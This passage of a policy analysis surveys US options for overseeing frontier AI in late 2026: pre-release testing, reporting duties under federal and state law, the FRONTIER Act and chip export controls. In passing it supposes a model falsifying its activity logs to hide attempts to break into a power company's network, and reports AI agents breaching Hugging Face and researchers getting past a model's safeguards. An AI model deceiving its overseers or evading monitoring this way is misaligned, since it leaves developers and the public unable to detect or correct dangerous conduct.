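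The threat of stricter rules is also less convincing if the president cannot lawfully impose a mandatory review, because it must then come mainly from the states or from a Congress whose bills Trump can veto.

Secrecy weakens the other incentive, because developers can suffer for skipping a test only if the public finds out. Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to use publicly disclosed, objective evaluations, but the order relies on a classified benchmark and an NSA decision. A developer that did badly on the classified tests might face no public criticism.

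#### Is advance warning enough?

A warning about hacking can be very useful. Ball and Frazier describe how CAISI could pass its findings to CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks. CISA could draw on its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help governments and companies find weak points, analyze malicious software and protect their networks. They stress that developers would stop cooperating if CISA didn't handle their information carefully.

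However, the fund can be used only if CISA's director first finds that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think that the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. They cite a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos model carried out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, work that would take people about 20 hours. This is good evidence that attacks would become easier, but it does not identify a particular attack, so a cautious director might conclude that the condition was not met.

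Two or three weeks may also be too short for the organizations that most need help. Ball and Frazier acknowledge that small businesses and nonprofits often lack the skills and money to protect their systems, and that state and local governments may be unable to act quickly. These organizations would need practical help during that time, as well as a warning.

The premise fails for dangers that outsiders cannot fix in a few weeks. A hospital can repair a flaw in its software before a new model is released, but outsiders have no equivalent repair for a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon or that its developer cannot control. In those cases, the warning protects people only if the developer changes or withholds the model. Ball and Frazier's argument is therefore much stronger for cyber defense than for AI safety in general.

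### If a developer refuses, leaves or ignores the result

Officials have already learned a good deal about what frontier models can do by testing them by agreement with their developers, including models the public has never used. But these agreements have not given officials a right to see the next model or the power to stop its release. The example of the two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, shows how much these limits matter.

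Birch declines to take part. Officials can still test its model after release, as any customer could, but only with the safeguards in place and without time to warn anyone. The Congressional Research Service calls this gap in coverage a weakness of the order and suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing before release.

A hypothetical developer, Alder, takes part in testing for a year and then leaves because a rival has started releasing models faster. Officials keep what they learned about Alder's older models, but that knowledge becomes less useful once Alder trains a much more capable one. Officials could offer better terms, such as a shorter review. They could also make testing a condition of federal contracts, but Alder could give up those contracts.

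Now suppose that Alder stays, and officials reviewing its new model find that it can break into hospital networks with little human help. Alder adds some safeguards, but the officials consider them inadequate, and Alder announces that it will release the model when the 30 days are over. The officials can try to persuade Alder to wait. They can also warn hospitals, help them repair their systems, and order civilian federal agencies to protect their own networks. But the order gives the officials no power to prevent the release, so they would need that power from another statute.

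## Duties to report risks and incidents

Testing agreements give officials only the information that developers choose to share. A reporting duty takes away that choice, but the word "reporting" covers three different obligations:

- Under a one-time demand, an official orders a company to answer particular questions by a deadline. The obligation ends when the company has answered.
- A standing duty to report to government applies to every company that meets a legal description. The company must report when a certain event happens or a certain date arrives, even if nobody asks.
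- A duty to publish puts the information in front of everyone, including customers, journalists and competitors.

Federal officials can already make one-time demands for information under the Defense Production Act and the FTC Act. Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act also supports a standing duty to report. Neither statute gives officials a general power to make AI developers publish their safety plans.

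A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed on a stock exchange to publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule could cover a costly theft of model weights, but probably not a dangerous near miss that left the company's value unchanged.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help presidents direct industry toward national defense. A president can use it to make companies prioritize federal contracts, or to support production with loans, purchases and subsidies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

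Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports and inspect records, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president can also use this power to study whether American industry can support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Officials must generally keep confidential answers secret, so section 705 is a poor basis for a duty to publish.

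BIS regularly uses this power to survey industries that matter to the military. In November 2026 it announced a survey with the Pentagon on obstacles to additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. The survey covers about 500 manufacturers, and Newsroom America lists it under the Act.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden applied the same power to AI in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most capable models. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to report:

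- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from physical and cyber attacks
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully.

Companies also had to report the location and size of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.

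BIS began with a one-time demand for information, a pilot survey in 2024. In September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have created a standing duty to report. Every quarter, companies would have told BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. The duty had already covered developers' plans to train models above its main threshold, but it ended just before they began to release those models.

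### Did the Act allow this?

The case for Biden's reading starts with the broad wording of section 705. The Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies, as well as military production. A government that buys AI for its armed forces also has reason to ask whether the models are reliable and whether a foreign state could steal them. BIS made a similar argument for its proposed rule. Unlike an order to stop training, a questionnaire lets the company continue.

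Critics objected that Congress wrote the Act to get goods produced, and that Biden was using it to supervise the safety of a commercial technology. Section 705 covers only information needed to administer the Act, so every question needs a link to one of the Act's purposes. That link is strong for questions about computing capacity or stolen weights, but weaker for a request for every red-team result from a model the military has no plans to buy. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether the link was strong enough, without deferring to BIS.

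Presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" when using the Defense Production Act. In October 2026, Trump used it to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that the Act has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. But many of these uses offer money to companies that want it, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a company that refused to hand over test results.

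The BIS surveys are a better precedent because they also require companies to provide information. They make a one-time survey of frontier developers fairly easy to defend. A permanent system of quarterly safety reports would be a larger step, and no court ruled on Biden's version before it ended. The major questions doctrine would probably be less of an obstacle to such a system than to a compute cap, since answering questions burdens a developer far less than giving up a training run.

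### Is the Act still in force?

The Defense Production Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but most of it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections with no expiry date, and section 705 is not among them.

Congress has recently renewed the Defense Production Act for only months at a time. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records. A temporary spending law set the current expiration date (Congressional Record, 2026). That law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

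In late November, lawmakers were still discussing another temporary spending bill. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the White House's requests for it. A separate bill would extend the Act until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it unanimously in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

A president could therefore order AI reports today without a new vote, but could not keep collecting them for long unless Congress renewed the Act. Renewal is much easier to pass than an AI safety bill, because Congress can include it in a larger bill without debating AI.

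### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is already using its own power to question developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

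The investigation needed no new law because the FTC can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company ignores a demand, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it, and a company that disobeys the court can face penalties for contempt. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025, it used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots.

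However, a model can be dangerous without being an unfair or deceptive product. The FTC could pursue false claims about safeguards, but it would have a harder case against a developer that made no promises and whose model mainly endangered people who had never used it. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and a small chance of a very large disaster does not easily meet that test.

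The demands also cover only what the FTC thinks to ask about. A developer that answers every question in October has no duty to tell the FTC about an incident in November, unless the demand covers later events. A settlement could impose a standing duty, but only on the company that signs it. The FTC's data security settlements, for example, often require outside audits for 20 years.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

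State legislatures have created the standing duties that federal agencies lack. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

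The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. Unless a company commits many violations, the fine is therefore more useful for formally establishing that the company broke the law than for deterring it financially.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. The main difference is that they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

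Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). All three states also require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

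An audit addresses a weakness in the other two laws. A company writes its own safety framework and usually knows better than anyone else whether it followed it. Without an auditor, the state may have to rely on the company's own account or on an employee willing to speak up.

A law that makes developers publish information is much more open to a First Amendment challenge than one that requires confidential reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain publicly how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that a safety framework also contains opinions, such as which risks are acceptable, whereas a report that someone stole a model's weights is much closer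 to a plain statement of fact.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that aimed to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considered burdensome. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt state rules.

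The order could not repeal any of these laws itself. Federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws, but an executive order needs a legal basis of its own, and no statute lets a president cancel state AI laws. The order therefore depends on other institutions:

- A court could strike down a state law for burdening interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on pork, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. SB 53 treats developers in California and elsewhere alike, which also makes it hard to attack on this ground.
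- The FCC could issue a rule that preempts state law, but only if a statute gave it power over AI models. Its main statute concerns communications by wire and radio. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the FCC could hardly argue that Congress had wanted to displace them.
- Commerce could withhold money if the funding statute allowed that condition, but a state that gave up the money could keep its law.

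New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. The order may still have discouraged other states, since a small state might not want to risk a lawsuit and lost funding over an AI law. But a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order would owe California the fine.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could override the state laws with a federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad draft that also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on July 23. If it hasn't passed by January, its sponsors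 will have to reintroduce it then.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, each adding to the one before. It predates Trahan's revisions of November 2026.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
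| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on internal risks every three months and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

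The spending test would cover some developers that the state laws miss. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on training and earned $100 million would be a large frontier developer under the bill but fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. A laboratory that sold nothing would still not be subject to the framework and audit duties.

The bill would require two kinds of outside check. The yearly audit would establish whether a company had followed its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The licensed organization would therefore assess whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain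 kinds.

That test would be hard to apply because assessors would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The developer would also hire its own assessor, as companies do with financial auditors. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would require assessors to be independent of the AI industry and require the Commerce Department to revoke the licenses of those that broke certain rules.

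Assessors would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so a developer could not keep a bad report from officials, which it could do under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Breaking the reporting or audit rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. The bill also includes emergency orders, which go well beyond reporting.

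### Should federal duties replace the state ones?

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The argument has some force for incident reports, because a developer dealing with a serious security breach should not have to spend its first three days comparing several states' definitions. A federal duty would also reach developers that do not operate in any of the three states.

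The dispute is mostly about what the states would lose. The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that this could displace the frontier laws of all three states. TensorFeed objected that the draft would replace SB 53's fines with a federal duty to report incidents, with no specified penalty.

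The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, because it wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The July bill moved in that direction, with daily fines and preemption limited to three functions. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the July bill, it would still displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and it lacks whistleblower protections.

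Developers would temporarily have fewer obligations than they do now if the state duties ended before the federal ones began. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer that refuses government testing, is large enough for all of these rules to cover it. On Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that a frontier model used inside the company has been falsifying its activity logs to hide its attempts to break into a power company's network. Nobody is hurt and there is no immediate danger to life.

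California's law and the FRONTIER Act both cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York based the final version of its law on California's. The table assumes that the incident meets all three definitions.

| Rules | Whom must Birch tell? | By when? | Maximum penalty |
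|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, if Congress has renewed it | Nobody, unless officials ask | The date in the demand | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| BIS's 2024 proposal, if it had taken effect | BIS, if its questions covered the incident | 30 days after BIS sent the questions | The same |
| FTC's existing powers | Nobody, unless the FTC asks | The date in the demand | Contempt penalties if Birch disobeys a court order |
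| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | March 16 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's AI oversight office | March 4 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | March 4 | $1 million per violation per day |

Illinois would require an incident report too. From 2028, Birch would face a yearly audit there, which might uncover an incident the company had failed to report.

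If a thief copied Birch's model weights and nobody was injured, Birch would not have to tell California, because SB 53 covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, and Birch would have 72 hours to report the theft. The two laws differ in the same way on loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, nobody was physically hurt, so California's loss-of-control category would not have covered the breach, but the federal definition probably would have.

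Birch might also decide not to report the incident. Officials cannot fine a company for hiding an incident they never hear about, and the engineers who found the false logs may be the only people who know. The whistleblower protections in the state laws are therefore important to enforcing them. If Congress replaced those laws without protecting the engineers, hidden incidents could become harder to detect even if the fine for hiding them went up.

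## Export controls on AI chips

Federal officials have a much firmer legal basis for controlling exports of AI chips than they had for making developers report on their models, which required stretching the Defense Production Act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) has no expiry date and lets the Commerce Department decide which goods and technologies need an export license. A developer that cannot get enough advanced chips will struggle to train a frontier model. Export controls can therefore slow foreign developers and make it harder for hostile governments to use AI in weapons or cyberattacks, but they do not make American developers' models safer.

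### How a license requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the Commerce Department's primary authority over exports of items with both civilian and military uses, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It covers shipments from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applies its rules to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American license to be shipped to Malaysia.

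BIS can attach a license requirement to:

- a type of chip and a destination, such as the most advanced chips going to China
- a use, such as training AI models for a Chinese company
- a named buyer, by putting it on a trade blacklist called the Entity List
- one exporter's sales, by sending that company an is-informed letter.

The exporter then applies for a license, and BIS consults other departments, such as Defense and State. BIS's rules set a review policy for each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption.

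If an exporter deliberately ships without a license, the people responsible face up to 20 years in prison, and the exporter faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal shipment of chips worth $100 million could cost the exporter $200 million. BIS can also ban a company from exporting. These penalties are a much stronger deterrent than the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53.

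### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's newest chip rule covers data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any overseas data center if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to these companies or to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

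The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

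Suppose a Japanese data center has 2,000 H200 chips and rents 500 to a Chinese developer. Those 500 chips total about 7.9 million TPP, so the rule does not require a license. If the developer asks for 800 chips, the total rises to about 12.6 million, and the operator needs a license before it agrees. Splitting the 800 chips between two linked data centers would not avoid the requirement, because BIS adds linked sites together. But if the developer used the chips only to recommend videos or products, an exception would apply.

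The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the final customer is, unless the receiving company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must get a license by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS is relying mainly on the data centers' need for more American chips, which gives it influence over foreign operators that American prosecutors may be unable to reach.

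### Why officials can act alone

BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after companies had to start complying. ECRA allows this because it exempts export control decisions from the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act. ECRA does require the executive branch to notify two congressional committees before changing the regulations, but the committees cannot veto the change.

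ECRA also excludes the provisions that companies normally use to challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. *Loper Bright* interpreted some of those provisions, so it may help exporters less than it helps companies challenging ordinary regulations. An exporter can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond ECRA, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Entity List restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company could not show that BIS had probably violated a clear command in the statute.

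The major questions doctrine is also a smaller threat to chip export controls than it would be to a domestic compute cap. ECRA expressly covers exports, and BIS routinely licenses them. A court would have more reason to intervene if BIS used the statute to control something that was not clearly an export.

### Seven changes in 22 months

An administration that can tighten controls quickly can also loosen them. Between January 2025 and November 2026, two administrations made the following major changes without a vote in Congress.

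| Date | Decision | Effect on chip sales | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issue the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Published rule |
| April 2025 | Require a license for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter | Notice to the company |
| May 2025 | Stop enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Announcement |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales to China again | Looser | Promise to grant licenses |
| January 2026 | Consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case | Looser | Published rule |
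| Mid-2026 | Enforce license requirements for Chinese companies' foreign operations | Tighter | Guidance |
| November 2026 | Restrict data centers that serve Chinese companies | Tighter | Published rule |

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule would have created worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled exports of some model weights. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule lost its force as soon as companies knew BIS would ignore violations, although BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

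The announcement also left companies unsure whether they still needed a license to send chips to the foreign operations of Chinese companies. About a year later, Commerce issued guidance over a weekend confirming that they did, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they had already received.

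Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within earlier limits, so the April 2025 license requirement closed the chip's intended market. When the administration reversed itself in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of these chips to China. That arrangement was legally doubtful because ECRA forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

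In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain more powerful chips with case-by-case review. The Federal Register notice (2026) requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chip, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers, that the buyer has adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance.

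The November rule came out days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, drew attention to Commerce's oversight of Nvidia's sales. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into chips diverted to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with all export controls.

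### Renting computing power

ECRA does not limit how many chips an American developer can buy from an American supplier and use in the United States. None of the chip bills now before Congress would change that, because they also concern access from abroad.

BIS's power over foreign customers who use American chips over the internet is less clear. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power this way was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

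The November rule narrows this gap by regulating the supply and use of the chips instead of the rental. If a data center in Japan starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license. That reasoning is harder to apply to chips in Virginia, because chips that an American data center buys domestically have not been exported. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

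The Remote Access Security Act would settle the main question by extending ECRA to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026. It had not become law by early December and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends. However, lawmakers have put related language on overseas data centers into the annual defense bill.

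### Location checks

A chip may end up somewhere other than the destination listed on its license application. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

BIS can make location checks a condition of an export license. It has less influence over exports that don't need one, and ECRA does not expressly direct it to require tracking features in every advanced chip. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. The act is one of three measures that congressional leaders have agreed to include in the defense bill.

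Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for US government audits. This policy could work sooner than a new regulation, but Nvidia could change it, and it does not bind other chipmakers.

### Limits a president cannot trade away

ECRA gives the executive branch wide discretion to approve sales as well as refuse them. The AI Overwatch Act, also meant for the defense bill, would limit that discretion. It would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

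The ban would limit a president more than the 30-day review would. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Blocking a license the president wanted to grant would therefore usually take two-thirds of both houses. The ban would apply without a further vote, but if Congress passed it this month for the minimum period, it would expire in mid-2028, before President Trump's term ends.

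The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls, since important suppliers are Dutch and Japanese. Negotiators have softened the servicing rules, so a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face a complete ban.

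The plan to add the three measures to the defense bill was public by July 2026, when Beijing objected that it threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, a Republican, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He signaled his support on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). As of December 5, Congress had yet to vote on the final text, which would then go to Trump.

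Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a better chance of passing in that bill than on their own. But leaders can remove a measure during negotiations. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have a similar proposal, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's bill.

Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump on export controls when he met President Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). After the Megaspeed affair, many Republicans joined them in calling for tighter rules, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress too, according to Tao's *US signals tighter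 chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026).

### Expert discretion or a bargaining item?

The main argument for leaving chip policy to officials is that the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. A statute that names today's best chip may be out of date in two years, and buyers look for ways around any fixed limit. Officials can respond by changing a threshold. Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can also add a country to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

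However, officials may not use this power promptly. BIS said in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, but took 18 months to do so. In that time, restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Congress might have been slow too, but the delay weakens the claim that discretion keeps policy up to date.

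The expertise of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also have had little influence on the outcome. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but Commerce had not. Trump described the disagreement as between someone who wants "to be friendly with China" and someone who wants "a blowup". These officials were disagreeing about relations with China, which technical knowledge of chips cannot settle.

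The strongest evidence that export controls become bargaining items comes from 2025. The H20 decision is one example. Another is a rule BIS issued that September, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

The evidence from November 2026 is mixed. AsiaOne notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before other high-level meetings, and this rule took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. But the Megaspeed affair gave the administration a separate reason to act that week. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third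 Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders then made no breakthrough on export controls. So Trump did not visibly trade the rule away, although he could still do so without asking Congress.

Congress could limit this risk and keep the advantages of discretion by passing a statute that bans sales of the most capable chips but lets BIS update the technical definition, add countries and close loopholes. The AI Overwatch Act's temporary ban is a step toward such a statute. However, a president could not then offer those chips to China in return for limits on dangerous AI development, and such a deal might do more for safety than the ban. Congress could let the president lift the ban with its approval, but any deal would then depend on a vote.

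## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models off the market

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. The order needed no vote and Anthropic obeyed it within hours, but no court ever decided whether the order was lawful.

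### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests related to hacking, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

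Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This kind of letter requires one company to have an export license, effective immediately, and BIS can issue it without publishing it or taking public comments first. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and Just Security notes that they often come before a public rule on the same subject.

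This letter was much broader. It required a license to export either model to any country or to provide it to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a company releases controlled technology to such a person on American soil, BIS's rules count this as a "deemed export" to the country the person comes from. The letter therefore covered a customer in Berlin, a German student in Boston and a German engineer in Anthropic's own office. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

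Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers that evening. A developer that already verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans.

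### The dispute about the risk

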